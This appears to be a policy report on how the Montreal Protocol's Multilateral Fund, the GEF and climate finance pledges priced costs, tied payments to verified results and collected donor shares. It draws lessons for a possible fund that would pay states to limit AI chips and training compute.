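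This would fall within the current limit of $9.00 per kilogram for foam makers that use HFCs. If the factory belonged entirely to local owners, its claim would be $11.20 per kilogram, which is above the limit. The fund could then pay $450,000 and leave the owners to find the other $110,000. The Committee has encouraged this kind of partial funding since 1995.

The transition period could cost the owners more than the limit does. If the extra operating cost is $60,000 a year and lasts ten years, giving up CFCs costs $500,000 + $600,000 = $1.1 million. Even a grant of $560,000 would cover only about half of that. A fund can therefore meet "all agreed incremental costs" and still leave a company to pay much of the cost itself.

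### Who decides what is agreed

The World Bank and UN agencies help countries prepare projects, the fund's secretariat reviews the costs, and the Executive Committee makes the final decision. The Committee also gained much of the power to interpret the list of costs. Under the draft of May 1990, the parties would have set the payment periods and written the guidelines for any cost the list left out. The 1992 version gave both tasks to the Committee, subject to any criteria the parties set. The Committee's double-majority rule prevents either donors or developing countries from defining the costs alone.

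India and Malaysia tried to change the list. UNEP's *Letter dated 9 May 1994 from the Deputy Secretary (Ozone)* (1994) records that India revised the proposal at the Committee's request. In UNEP's *Decision VI/18*, the parties sent it to a working group. The attempt seems to have failed, since the list UNEP publishes is still the 1992 version.

Developing countries got some protection from the limits on cost per kilogram. UNEP's *Report of the Twelfth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group* (1995) includes a recommendation that the fund should eventually pay for every eligible project, however poor its cost-effectiveness. An expensive project might have to wait, but the Committee should not reject it solely because of its cost.

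At the same 1995 meeting, governments argued over factories that had expanded to export. A group of rich countries complained that some producers in developing countries were selling CFCs aggressively to other developing countries. They proposed restricting this trade and said the fund should pay less when it closed plants that had expanded. India replied that the treaty would soon cap production anyway and the restriction would give the remaining suppliers a monopoly.

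Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reported that Indian CFC producers were unhappy that the government expected them to stop production on a tight schedule while the aid went elsewhere. It also reported that a grant for the producers was on its way.

The arguments started again with the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added HFCs to the treaty. The parties asked the Committee for new cost guidelines within two years, but it took until December 2024 to agree on them. One issue was whether to pay the same factory twice. Many companies had switched from CFCs to HFCs, some of them with the fund's money, and now had to switch again. The Committee decided that these companies could claim on the same terms as companies converting for the first time. A company that moves to a less harmful HFC because nothing better is available may later qualify for another grant.

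The 2024 guidelines also allow compensation for "lost profit" when a plant that makes HFCs closes or cuts its output, and payments to workers who lose their jobs. The fund's definition of cost goes beyond machinery. But the Committee will decide these claims case by case, after countries have officially reported their production. TEAP expects no such payments in 2027–2029, because output in China and India is already well below the treaty's limits.

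Some points were still unsettled when UNEP reported in August 2025, including how to count reductions in the HFCs used to repair and maintain equipment in larger countries. The Committee will also review its funding for this work in 2028. Small countries already receive fixed sums towards their first 10% cut in HFCs. A country that uses 10 tonnes a year for servicing gets $135,000, or $13.50 per kilogram, while one that uses 350 tonnes gets $360,000, or about $1 per kilogram. Even so, Cuba complained in July 2026 that small countries' costs were not proportional to their consumption, according to UNEP's *Draft report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026). An office or a training course costs much the same however little refrigerant a country uses.

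The parties also wanted to know whether the limits overstated the real costs, so they asked TEAP to base its 2026 estimate partly on what past projects had cost. For the remaining use of HCFCs, an older group of CFC substitutes, TEAP estimated a bill for 2027–2029 of $428 million using past averages and $549 million, or 28% more, using the limits in the guidelines. Both figures depend on TEAP's assumptions, but the gap suggests that donors would overpay if the fund treated its limits as standard prices.

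### The GEF's broader baseline

The Multilateral Fund's baseline is usually an existing factory, whose chemical use is known and whose suppliers can quote prices for new machines. The GEF's baseline is what the country would otherwise have done for its own development.

Suppose a government plans to spend $10 million on managing a river for its farmers, and also protecting a rare fish would raise the cost to $14 million. The incremental cost is $4 million. But if the government says it would have spent only $7 million without the fish protection, the incremental cost rises to $7 million. Suppliers' quotes can't establish what the government would have spent, and the government gains by understating this baseline. The reference levels that negotiators use for forests have the same problem.

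The GEF Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of Incremental Cost Assessment* (2007) gives the full results of a 2006 study of how well these calculations worked. The evaluators checked 140 projects that the GEF had approved in 2005 against its reporting rules, and studied the technical quality of the calculations in a sample of 86. They also interviewed 55 people who designed or reviewed projects, visited four countries, and surveyed 119 people online.

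Most projects fell short of the GEF's requirements. About 64% covered only three of the six required topics, and more than three-quarters handled the scope of the analysis, the global benefits or the process of reaching agreement poorly or not at all. Over a third compared at most one alternative with the baseline, so they could not show they had chosen the cheapest. About 90% of the agency staff the evaluators interviewed did not know they had to report how the parties had agreed on the cost.

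Better training might have fixed some of this, but the evaluators found a more basic problem, which was that project designers usually did the calculation last, after the GEF had in effect decided how much to give. The size of the grant depended on the money available, the country, and how much others would contribute. Consultants then worked backwards, dividing a fixed budget into parts that the GEF could pay for and parts that it could not. They often copied earlier successful applications. On average, the GEF paid about 40% of the incremental cost, and other funders covered the rest.

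The GEF tried to develop a consistent method through a research programme that began in 1993, but the programme became inactive in 1999 and the GEF cancelled it in 2003 with much of its money unspent. The evaluators concluded that the hope of a single quantitative method for all projects had been "clearly unrealistic".

They still judged that the principle itself was "alive and well", because most projects aimed at global benefits and attracted money from other funders. This conclusion is less well supported than their findings about the calculations. Contributions from other funders show that they valued a project, but the project might have gone ahead without the GEF. The survey also included few people from the recipients' side, since only 8% of those who completed it were the GEF's official contacts in national governments.

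The GEF Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of Incremental Cost Assessment* (2006) proposed a draft decision that would have ended the requirement to calculate incremental costs. In December 2006 the GEF's Council agreed that the process added no value to projects, but chose to reform it. Project documents would have to explain in words why the GEF's money was additional, and staff would track global benefits and other funders' contributions until the project ended. The Council asked the secretariat to present the detailed reforms in June 2007.

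### Costs that fit an AI agreement

The Multilateral Fund's method would suit the administrative costs of an AI agreement, such as licensing offices, chip registers and inspections. The fund already pays for similar work. By late 1995 it had approved $11.1 million to strengthen ozone offices in 59 countries, an average of less than $190,000 each. It also pays to train customs officers, and in July 2026 it set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects in atmospheric monitoring, which helps to detect unexpected emissions (Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026)). An AI licensing office would need money for as long as the agreement lasted, so funding it only for a short transition period would not work. The ozone fund is a precedent for long-term funding, because TEAP's estimate for 2027–2029 still includes money for national ozone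 offices.

Suppose a country needs 30 licensing officers and inspectors at $50,000 each, and would have hired ten of them anyway to enforce its own AI laws. Its incremental cost is $1 million a year, plus perhaps $400,000 to set up a chip register. The country and the fund could still disagree about whether it would have hired those ten, but at most $500,000 a year would be in dispute. The fund could limit what it pays per registered chip or per inspection. If a country had to replace its chips with ones that inspectors could monitor, the fund could pay for the monitoring features but not for any extra speed. A cut-off date for eligibility would stop companies from building data centres in order to be paid for closing them.

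A compensation fund could price forgone profit only in narrow cases. If an agreement shut an existing data centre, the fund could estimate the lost profit from the centre's accounts, as the ozone fund may do for an HFC plant. Profits from models not yet trained would depend on a country's whole future development, and the GEF could not produce reliable baselines even for much smaller projects. The fund could not price lost power at all. In the participation condition, B + P ≥ C + V, the fund sets P equal to the part of C that it accepts, so a state will join only if B is at least as large as V plus the part of C that the fund leaves out. For the United States or China, that part would be most of the loss.

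## Whether payment can be tied to verified results

After a fund and a government agree on a price, they still have to agree on what the government must do to get the money. In its early years the Multilateral Fund mostly paid for individual factories to replace their equipment, and a country could collect many such grants while its total use of CFCs kept growing. The fund now also signs multi-year agreements, in which a government promises to keep national consumption below a yearly limit and receives the money in instalments as long as it does. These agreements make it harder to collect money without results, but some time after 2012, foam makers in China went back to using a CFC that the fund had paid the country to stop producing.

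### From single factories to whole industries

China's 1993 national plan set voluntary goals for 1996. According to Zhao and Ortolano, production of ozone-depleting substances exceeded the goal by 94% and consumption by 65%.

In China, a grant to one factory did not stop another from expanding. More than 1,000 small foam makers got no money, and many did not know about the fund or the need to cut CFCs. Industrial ministries had a reason to overstate their factories' CFC use, since higher figures could bring in more grants. Until 1997 the national environmental agency did not involve its local bureaus, so it could not check the ministries' figures. Officials in Beijing also had too little time and staff to find out whether finished projects had met their goals.

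The fund's secretariat introduced a different method, the sector plan, in 1995. The Executive Committee approves money for a whole industry and releases it year by year if the industry meets its targets. China first used a sector plan in 1998, for halons. Zhao found the method far more effective than funding single projects because it "closed major loopholes". The most obvious loophole is that one factory can convert while a competitor expands. Under a sector plan, that expansion may make the industry miss its target and lose the next payment.

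*Implementing international environmental treaties in developing countries* also concludes that sector funding did more to change how China's government and industries behaved. China met the 1999 freeze on CFCs. But the environmental agency had brought in its local bureaus two years earlier, and they had begun to inspect factories and report their own figures. The approaching deadline also gave officials a reason to act. It is therefore hard to say how much of the improvement came from the new way of paying. Sector plans also give governments an incentive to overstate their consumption at the start, because doing so may get them a looser limit.

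In March 2001 the fund adopted a strategy that encouraged sector and national plans (Kelly, *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, 2004). It had concentrated on large, easily identified users during its first decade and now had to reach many small businesses. The fund also uses national plans for HFCs. Egypt's plan aims for a 15% cut by 2029 and 22% by 2030 (Multilateral Fund, *2025*, 2025).

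### China's agreements

In 1999 the Executive Committee approved $150 million for China to close all its CFC factories over ten years, the environmental news site edie reported. China and India both sat on the six-country subgroup that worked out this agreement and a similar one for India, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

A later agreement covers China's consumption of HCFCs, the less harmful substitutes for CFCs. Under the Multilateral Fund's *Updated Agreement Between the Government of China and the Executive Committee*, China would receive $270 million to bring its consumption 10% below the starting level by 2015. The agreement sets its limits in tonnes weighted by damage to the ozone layer.

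| Year | Treaty limit (weighted tonnes) | Agreement limit (weighted tonnes) | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | None | None | $127.0 million |
| 2012 | None | None | $32.9 million |
| 2013 | 19,269 | 18,865 | $37.8 million |
| 2014 | 19,269 | 18,865 | $32.4 million |
| 2015 | 17,342 | 16,979 | $39.9 million |

The national limits were about 2% stricter than the treaty's, and five industries had their own limits. Before each tranche, China had to show that it had stayed within the national limit in every year for which data were due, and an independent body normally had to verify this. China also needed an enforceable system of licences and quotas.

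Inspectors had to check factory conversions separately by visiting a random sample of at least 5% of the production lines that had finished converting in a given year. The sample had to cover at least 10% of the HCFCs that the industry had phased out. China also had to have spent more than 20% of the previous tranche.

If China broke the agreement, it lost its right to be paid on schedule, and the Committee could restore the money once China had met its obligations. The Committee could also deduct $160 for every weighted kilogram over the limit, twice the grant's average payment of about $80 per kilogram phased out. If China had kept its 2015 consumption at the 2014 limit, it would have been 1,886.5 tonnes over the 2015 limit, and the deduction would have come to $302 million, more than the whole grant.

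The payment schedule weakened this threat. The Committee considered each tranche at its last meeting of the year, before that year's consumption data were due. The first three tranches therefore came before anyone could verify compliance with any limit. Only the last two, worth $72 million or 27% of the total, depended on verified national consumption. The 2015 limit, the only one below the starting level, came too late to affect any tranche, so the Committee's main leverage over compliance that year was China's need for money for later stages. But factories need new machines before they can stop using a chemical, so a fund that pays for equipment cannot withhold all the money until the end.

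The verification also had limits. The World Bank, after consulting China, chose the body that verified national consumption. The Bank also managed the plan for polyurethane foam, for which it was due $5.3 million in fees. China calculated its consumption from official records of production, imports and exports. A verifier could find mistakes in those records but not illegal production, which would not appear in them.

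China also agreed to close its HCFC factories. UNEP (2013) put the first stage at $95 million over four years, with verification before any further award. The total could reach $385 million by 2030, according to IISD (2013), a research institute. A factory that takes the money is not allowed to switch to making HCFCs as feedstock (raw material for other chemicals), a use the Montreal Protocol does not limit. Without that rule, a factory could take the money and keep producing HCFCs for different customers.

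### When a country falls short

Breaches of the treaty itself go to the Implementation Committee, whose ten members represent governments. A government can report another country or itself, and the committee can also take up a problem without a formal complaint. It can question governments and publish its conclusions, but only the annual meeting of the parties can make decisions. Victor studied the committee's work through 1995 and found that the meeting almost always followed its advice.

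Most of the early cases concerned missing data. In 1993 the committee invited nine countries to explain why they had not reported their baseline figures, which the treaty uses to measure later cuts. Six attended, and five countries brought the figures or sent them shortly before the meeting. Victor thinks grants for collecting data achieved more than this questioning did.

In 1994, the parties decided that a country could lose its funding if it still had no baseline a year after the fund had approved its national programme and the country had begun projects to build up its ozone office. When Mauritania persistently failed to report, the committee recommended withdrawing its Article 5 status, and therefore its access to the fund, and Mauritania sent the data within days.

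Reporting data is much easier than closing an industry, however, and the threat did not cover the annual data that countries also had to submit. Victor warned against using the threat widely, because countries that lost their grants might keep making the chemicals outside the treaty. Reporting has since improved. In 1995 about half the parties had not yet reported for 1993, whereas 194 of 198 had reported for 2024 by the end of October 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025).

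Russia, Belarus and Ukraine were a harder case. They were outside Article 5, so they had to eliminate CFCs by 1 January 1996 without the Multilateral Fund's help. In 1995 Russia led a request for five more years on behalf of itself, Belarus, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Poland. The Implementation Committee treated the request as an admission that the countries would fail to comply, and considered each country separately. Bulgaria and Poland thought they might still comply in 1996.

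The GEF was willing to pay for the other three, but it would not approve further projects until the committee had broadly approved their plans. The committee found all three plans inadequate and asked for more technical detail and a clearer political commitment. It also demanded baseline data that Russia had not provided despite repeated requests, and Russia supplied it. The parties decided that if questions later arose about the three countries' reports or actions, payments should depend on resolving those questions with the committee. They also restricted the re-export of Russian chemicals through neighbouring countries, over Russia's objection.

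In Victor's study, this is the clearest case of a fund withholding money. It worked partly because the GEF relied on a separate body to judge compliance. But many observers privately doubted Russia's figures, and nobody had an independent way to check them. The money also didn't bring Russia into compliance in time for its 1996 targets.

### Carbon credits for HFC-23

Paying for results can make a problem worse if the fund rewards the wrong result. HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a carbon market that the Kyoto Protocol created, factories in developing countries could earn credits by burning the gas instead of releasing it. Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, writes that this led factories to produce HFC-23 so that they could burn it for credits.

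Suppose a factory can run its process to produce either 200 or 300 tonnes of HFC-23 a year. If it earns $50,000 in credits for each tonne it burns, it makes an extra $5 million by producing 300. Burning the additional 100 tonnes does not help the climate, because the factory would not otherwise have produced them.

China's HCFC agreement avoids this by fixing the payments in advance and making them conditional on the country keeping its HCFC use within a limit. A factory that uses more HCFCs brings the country closer to its limit and earns nothing extra.

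### The return of CFC-11

All countries had agreed to phase out CFCs by 2010. In May 2018, as Yang recounts, American and European scientists reported in *Nature* that CFC-11, once used to make foam, was disappearing from the atmosphere only about half as fast as it had between 2002 and 2012. They estimated extra emissions of 13,000 tonnes a year since 2013, give or take 5,000. The gas probably came from new production, most likely in East Asia.

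The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, then bought chemical samples from Chinese suppliers online and tested them. It found CFC-11 in the ready-mixed chemicals that factories use to make rigid foam. It estimated that China emitted between 10,307 and 12,165 tonnes of CFC-11 a year from 2012 to 2017.

If EIA's explanation is right, the HCFC cuts that the Multilateral Fund was paying for helped to bring back a more harmful chemical, CFC-11. China tightened its fire and energy-efficiency standards for buildings in 2012 and began to phase out HCFC-141b, a chemical used in foam, the following year. HCFC prices rose, and some foam makers secretly went back to CFC-11. China's reports under the HCFC agreement would not have revealed the switch, because the agreement's limits covered only HCFCs.

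China at first called EIA's accusations baseless. Its inspectors then visited 1,172 companies between August and October 2018, found CFC-11 in products from ten of them, and discovered two production sites with a total of 29.9 tonnes, less than 0.3% of EIA's estimate of China's annual emissions. Later studies traced over half of the unexpected emissions to China, mainly the east of the country. The source of the rest is uncertain because few monitoring stations cover other parts of Asia, Africa or South America. The emissions fell sharply after the inspections, which suggests that the crackdown deterred far more production than the inspectors found.

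China acknowledged that its monitoring was "extremely weak", introduced rewards for informants and later increased its fines. Japan had warned that it might be difficult to keep supporting the fund at the same level if recipients were still producing CFC-11. But Yang notes that China avoided both formal blame and a penalty. The agreement to close China's CFC factories gave the fund little leverage, since the ten years of payments should have ended before the emissions rose, which would have left the fund no further payment to withhold.

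### The unexplained HFC-23

Since about 2015, the HFC-23 emissions that countries report have been far below what scientists infer from atmospheric measurements. The treaty's expert panels put the gap at 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes in 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The market for HFC-23 credits ended in 2015, so one suspicion is that factories stopped burning the gas when they were no longer paid to. TEAP called any such link speculative, but it found no new industry or source that could account for the gap.

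Governments have struggled to agree even on where to look. In Nairobi in November 2025, one delegation proposed asking the panels for more detail on the discrepancy in eastern China. Others objected to naming a region, and the parties removed the reference. The Ozone Secretariat reported that in Kigali a year later, the parties encouraged countries to share data voluntarily and asked for more scientific analysis, but could not agree on terms for new monitoring stations.

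China has announced stronger monitoring and reporting of HFC-23 from its HCFC-22 factories, according to IGSD's *China issues national plan to strengthen the management of ozone depleting substances*. Experts interviewed for Inside Climate News' *China Just Entered a Major International Climate Agreement* expected such monitoring to be difficult even in the best circumstances.

The Multilateral Fund could hardly stop a payment on the evidence of atmospheric measurements, which can point to a region but don't identify the factory responsible. The countries' own reports don't account for all the gas measured. The parties also have no rule about who must explain the difference between measured and reported emissions, or what happens if nobody does.

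### What could trigger an AI payment

An AI fund could count chips and data centres and set a limit on each country's total computing capacity, like China's limit on HCFCs. Inspectors could weight each chip by its processing power and compare the country's register with chipmakers' sales records. Suppose the records show 100,000 chips entering a country, the register lists 92,000, and inspectors have seen 3,000 destroyed. The other 5,000 might be in a warehouse, in another country or in a hidden data centre. The HFC-23 dispute suggests that the agreement should settle in advance how to handle such gaps, for example by letting the fund withhold part of the next payment until the government accounts for the chips. Governments would reasonably want a right of appeal, because sales records can also be wrong.

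The fund should pay a country for staying under its limit, not for each chip it gives up. If the fund paid $20,000 for an old chip worth $5,000, a government could hand over its old chips, buy newer ones and later sell those to the fund too. The fund should also tie more of its money to verified results than China's agreement did. It would need to pay for inspectors and monitoring equipment at the start, but it could pay for restraint after each verified year, for as long as the restraint lasted.

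Large training runs can also be counted, but they are harder to verify than chips. A data centre's records could show how much computing each job used, but the operator could falsify them or split one run among several sites. The fund could pay for compliance with a training limit only if inspectors or monitoring built into the chips could check those records.

A fund would have almost nothing to count when measuring progress in algorithms, because a better training method may exist only in a laboratory's private files. A limit on chips could push developers towards this kind of research, as the limit on HCFCs may have pushed foam makers back to CFC-11. The fund could lower its compute limit only in response to improvements it knew about.

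Secret projects are harder still to detect. Scientists could detect CFC-11 from outside China because the gas spread through the atmosphere. A hidden training run leaves only indirect signs, such as chip purchases and heavy electricity use. Even a system that tracked every registered chip would miss unregistered ones. The fund could instead pay governments for steps that make cheating easier to expose, such as admitting inspectors at short notice, opening electricity records and protecting informants, although a government could do all of this and still be hiding a project.

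## Whether donors pay their shares

A fund can reward a country for meeting its targets only if donors have supplied the money. The Multilateral Fund bills each donor according to a formula, while the GEF asks donors what they are willing to give. Neither can force a donor to pay, and each fund's latest funding round was smaller than the one before.

### How the funds divide the bill

The Multilateral Fund bases its shares on the UN scale of assessments, which depends mainly on national income. Only countries outside Article 5 owe anything, so a donor's share is roughly its UN percentage divided by the total for all donors. If the donors' percentages add up to 70, a country that pays 7% of the UN budget pays 10% of the fund's. A ceiling on the largest donor's share raises the other donors' shares somewhat. China pays about a fifth of the UN budget but owes the fund nothing because it is an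 Article 5 country.

Suppose the donors together owe $360 million and the largest owes 22%, or $79 million. If it pays nothing, either the fund shrinks to $281 million or the other donors pay 28% more to fill the gap. In the second case, a donor with a 10% share would pay $46 million instead of $36 million. If a donor with share s drops out, the others' bills rise by s ÷ (1 − s), so losing a donor with a 40% share would raise them by two-thirds. The parties fix the shares for three years at a time, so an unexpected default leaves the fund short.

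The Global Environment Facility (GEF) has no such formula. Donors start from their shares of the previous round, known as basic shares, and can add voluntary top-ups. For the 2026–2030 round, the GEF set a minimum contribution of 4.5 million SDRs (the International Monetary Fund's accounting unit), or roughly $6 million, for governments that wanted to take part in the negotiations. South Korea pledged exactly that amount in November 2026. If a large donor stays away, the others don't have to cover the difference, and the fund shrinks unless they volunteer more.

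After pledging, however, most GEF donors deposit an "instrument of commitment", which legally binds them to pay the full amount in four equal yearly instalments. Governments that cannot bind their legislatures deposit a qualified version, which commits them to pay part of the sum and use their best efforts to get the rest approved. Donors can also pay with promissory notes, which the GEF cashes as its projects need the money, over up to ten years.

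The table gives the size of selected rounds, including money carried over from earlier ones. The last GEF figure covers only pledges made by November 2026.

| Multilateral Fund round | $ million | GEF round | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | 240 | 1994–1998 | 2.0 |
| 1997–1999 | 540 | 2002–2006 | 3.0 |
| 2009–2011 | 490 | 2010–2014 | 4.3 |
| 2018–2020 | 540 | 2018–2022 | 4.1 |
| 2024–2026 | 965 | 2022–2026 | 5.3 |
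| 2027–2029 | 695 | 2026–2030 | Over 4.5 |

These figures are not adjusted for inflation. American prices have roughly doubled since the late 1990s, so the Multilateral Fund's new budget will buy less than its $540 million budget did then.

### The gap in Kigali

TEAP's final estimate for 2027–2029 was $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, slightly lower than its first estimate, from May 2026. The $695 million that the parties agreed on in Kigali is 41–57% of the final estimate, and the $360 million of new contributions is 21–29%.

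Governments had been arguing about the estimate for a year. At the parties' 2025 meeting in Nairobi, according to EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* (2025), donors wanted TEAP's estimate to cover only the cost of meeting the treaty's limits. Developing countries also wanted it to include related work, such as saving energy and dealing with old refrigerants. The parties settled on a method based on compliance that would also take account of their other decisions.

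When TEAP presented its figures in Bangkok in July 2026, donors objected that it had measured cuts from each country's official baseline instead of from the country's current use. The baseline for HFCs includes an allowance for HCFCs, so it can be well above current use. If a country has a baseline of 1,000 tonnes and must cut by 10%, TEAP would count the cost of cutting 100 tonnes. But if the country uses only 850 tonnes, it is already below its limit of 900 and may need little money to stay there. TEAP replied that its instructions required this method. It conceded that it had been optimistic in assuming that the 19 developing countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would all join by the end of 2029.

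The donors also objected that money had gone unspent. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), Australia and the United States said that the previous round had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and New Zealand complained that overestimates produce large rollovers. In Nairobi the United States had predicted that the Executive Committee would approve spending little more than half of that round's budget. The $335 million carried over is about a third of the budget, so the fund seems to have used more than the United States expected, though much less than the parties had planned.

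Indonesia, Türkiye, China and Lebanon argued that their needs were growing and that the budget should match TEAP's estimate. Others wanted a higher estimate because TEAP's left out digital tools and the collection and disposal of used refrigerants. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), one of the task force's leaders says funding would be insufficient for countries that use small amounts of refrigerant. After the Kigali decision, many delegates said the sum did not reflect real needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat called the support "adequate".

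A fund can have unspent money because it is slow to approve projects, so a surplus is weak evidence that countries need less money. Duval (1999) reports in *The Future of the Montreal Protocol* that by October 1994 the Multilateral Fund had paid out only $25 million of the $216 million it had received. Officials blamed administrative problems and late contributions. A year later, countries were submitting more projects than the fund could afford.

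Something similar may have happened in 2024–2026. The Executive Committee did not agree on cost guidelines for HFCs until December 2024, when a third of the round was over. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), the committee had approved $174.5 million by October 2026 for first-stage plans to cut HFCs in 91 countries, an average of about $1.9 million each. Many of these countries will need more for later stages. Donors had good reason to question TEAP's baseline method, but the rollover does not show that demand will stay low now that countries have plans and the fund has rules for pricing them.

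A small budget may also only delay costs. According to allAfrica, TEAP told governments that they could move costs between funding rounds, and it expects needs of $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion in 2030–2032. Developing countries cannot delay their deadlines as easily. They must complete the HCFC phase-out by 1 January 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment.

### The GEF's 2026 round

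Donors initially pledged $3.9 billion to the GEF's 2026–2030 round, about a quarter less than the $5.3 billion of the previous round. The total had not changed by early June, when the GEF's council and assembly met in Uzbekistan. IISD reported that some participants were disappointed and hoped for more pledges at the year's conferences on climate, biodiversity and desertification. Denmark then pledged 800 million kroner at the climate conference in November, which left the total about 15% below the previous round.

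The GEF may have a little more to spend than the pledges suggest, because it invests money that projects have not yet used. It expected to earn $197 million from these investments during the 2022–2026 round, but had earned $647 million by July 2025 because of higher interest rates. That gain is unlikely to recur if rates fall, and a fund earns less interest if it spends its money faster.

The United States' position is less clear. In May 2025 the White House proposed a budget with no money for the GEF, though Congress decides what the government spends. When the GEF announced the $3.9 billion, it published statements of support from Germany, Spain and Mexico but no breakdown by country, so we can't tell from the total whether the United States contributed. The Multilateral Fund's formula, by contrast, assigns the United States a share whether or not the administration approves of the fund.

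### Who has fallen behind, and why

Unpaid contributions, or arrears, were a problem for the Multilateral Fund from the start. By October 1994 it had received only 55% of the $393 million that donors had pledged since 1991, and India threatened to leave the treaty if donors did not pay. Many payments were merely late. According to Duval, donors eventually paid around 88% of their contributions for 1991–1995.

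Russia and other former Soviet states owed much of the unpaid money. Their arrears resulted largely from the fund's formula, which charged them as donors alongside rich countries because they did not qualify under Article 5, even though their economies were collapsing. Pressing them for the money would have achieved little. Recipients, who saw the missing contributions as a broken promise, had little sympathy for them.

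The United States could afford its contributions to the GEF, so its arrears reflected political priorities more than hardship. Presidents pledged money that Congress then declined to provide in full, and by 2002 the United States owed about $210 million from earlier rounds. The Bush administration asked Congress to pay this off over three years.

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) counts arrears as part of the money available for the next round. If donors pledge $4 billion in new money and still owe $200 million, the GEF plans $4.2 billion of projects. It ends the round $200 million short if the arrears are never paid. The GEF defends this practice by arguing that countries waiting for their projects will press the debtors to pay. It limits the damage by approving projects only when it has the money in hand, so the recipients whose projects come last bear the loss.

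Donors can fail to pay even very small shares. The Ozone Secretariat runs on a separate trust fund, with a 2027 budget of just under $5.8 million. In July 2026 its head warned that if only 75% of contributions arrived and spending continued as usual, the fund's reserves would fall below the required level by 2031 and the office could not operate.

### Whether non-payment breaches the Protocol

The United States has argued that donors have no legal duty to pay the bills they receive from the Multilateral Fund, although the bills look compulsory. Duval, then a law student, sets out the case against that view. Under Article 10(6), the fund "shall be financed by contributions" from donors, the countries outside Article 5, while contributions by other parties "shall be encouraged". If the drafters had meant payment to be optional for donors too, they would have had no reason to treat the two groups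 differently. Donors also agreed in a binding treaty to base their shares on the UN scale.

The wording supports Duval, but the parties have never settled the question. In 1992 they considered a list of situations that would count as non-compliance, including failure to pay into the fund. They did not adopt it, mainly because they disagreed over whether contributions were legally binding.

The sentence about other parties could matter more as some developing countries grow richer. In July 2026 the EU cited Article 10 in the budget debate. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin paraphrases the article as encouraging non-Article 5 countries to contribute, which reverses the text Duval quotes. The EU may have meant that countries such as China should start to pay.

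A recipient that wants to force a donor to pay has few good options. It could complain to the Implementation Committee, but donors would probably block penalties against one of their own. It could leave the treaty after four years of membership and a year's notice, but it would then lose its grants and face the trade restrictions on non-members. Under the general law of treaties, it could suspend its obligations towards a donor that had committed a serious breach. But it would still owe the same cuts to every other member, and those cuts would protect the ozone layer for the donor too.

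Duval expects more from collective pressure. Developing countries could publicly name the donors that have not paid and use their votes to block earlier deadlines. For a country that cannot comply without more aid, Duval considers a notice under the Protocol's contingency clause the best option. All of these methods work better against donors that value their reputation or want a stricter treaty, and have little effect on a government that no longer wants the programme.

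A donor that deposits an unqualified instrument of commitment with the GEF legally owes the money. If the instrument is qualified, payment still depends on approval by the donor's legislature. Pledging is voluntary, so the GEF cannot bill a country that never pledged.

### Who would pay for an AI fund

Voluntary contributions would be quicker to arrange, but an AI fund would then have to persuade its donors in every funding round. The Adaptation Fund, which helps countries cope with climate change, has missed its annual target of $300 million since 2022. At the 2025 climate conference it received pledges of $134.93 million, according to IIED's *Putting pledges into practice*. A capacity fund could survive such a shortfall by training fewer people, but a restraint fund would have to break its promise to countries that had already closed data centres.

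Assessed shares would be better for a restraint fund, but the choice of formula would determine how much the fund depended on one or two states. Under the UN scale, the United States would owe 22% and China about 20%. If neither paid, a $3 billion fund would collect only $1.74 billion, and the other members would have to pay 72% more to make up the difference. If the fund copied the ozone treaty and exempted developing countries, China might owe nothing. A charge based on each country's share of AI chips would require China to pay but make the fund even more dependent on the United States. If the United States held 60% of the chips and refused to pay, the other members would have to pay 150% more.

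Companies could pay instead, through a levy on chips or large data centres. If annual sales of AI chips came to $300 billion, a 1% levy would raise $3 billion. The levy would be fairly easy to collect because few companies design or make advanced chips. The money could also go to the fund without a yearly vote in each legislature. But the companies' home governments would have to impose the levy and could repeal it. Most leading chip designers are American, so the fund would still depend on the US government. Voluntary donations from companies would be even less secure, because a company could stop giving after a bad year or a dispute over regulation.

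The agreement could reduce these risks by stating explicitly that non-payment is a breach, which the ozone parties never managed to do. It could also require donors to deposit promissory notes for the whole payment period before any recipient gives up equipment that would be hard to replace. A donor could still refuse to honour its notes, so the agreement would need a penalty that matters to a rich state, such as losing its vote or its right to buy chips from other members. No such penalty would reliably make the United States pay, because it could do without the vote and its companies design most of the chips. A fund that promised payments over many years would therefore need enough reserves to keep paying recipients while its members replaced the American share.

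## What happened to the climate finance pledges

The Multilateral Fund bills each donor for its contribution. In 2009 rich countries made a much larger pledge on climate change, to "mobilise" $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, but no government had to provide a set share. They reached the total two years late, on a count that many recipients dispute, and have since replaced the pledge with a goal three times as large.

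### A promise without shares

Governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 hoping to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. Rich countries wanted the large developing countries, above all China, to limit their emissions and let outsiders check the results. According to the OECD, which tracks the goal at the donors' request, the $100 billion was to come "in the context of meaningful mitigation [emissions-cutting] action and transparency on implementation". The conference never formally adopted the accord containing this offer, but *Beyond the $100 billion* recounts that the parties formalised the goal a year later and reaffirmed it in the Paris Agreement of 2015.

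The donors made the commitment jointly and did not assign each country a share, partly because private investment could count towards the total. A treaty can require a government to provide public money, but not what companies may decide to invest. American presidents also could not promise money on behalf of Congress. *Rich countries met $100bn climate-finance goal by 'relabelling existing aid'* (Gabbatiss, 2024) quotes the campaigner Harjeet Singh, who suspects that developed countries also wanted "to keep their financial responsibilities ambiguous". When the total for 2020 was $16.7 billion short, nobody could show which government owed the difference.

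The accord was just as vague about what donors would get in return. It did not specify which emission cuts the $100 billion would buy, or from which countries, so donors had no basis for withholding money from a country that did little.

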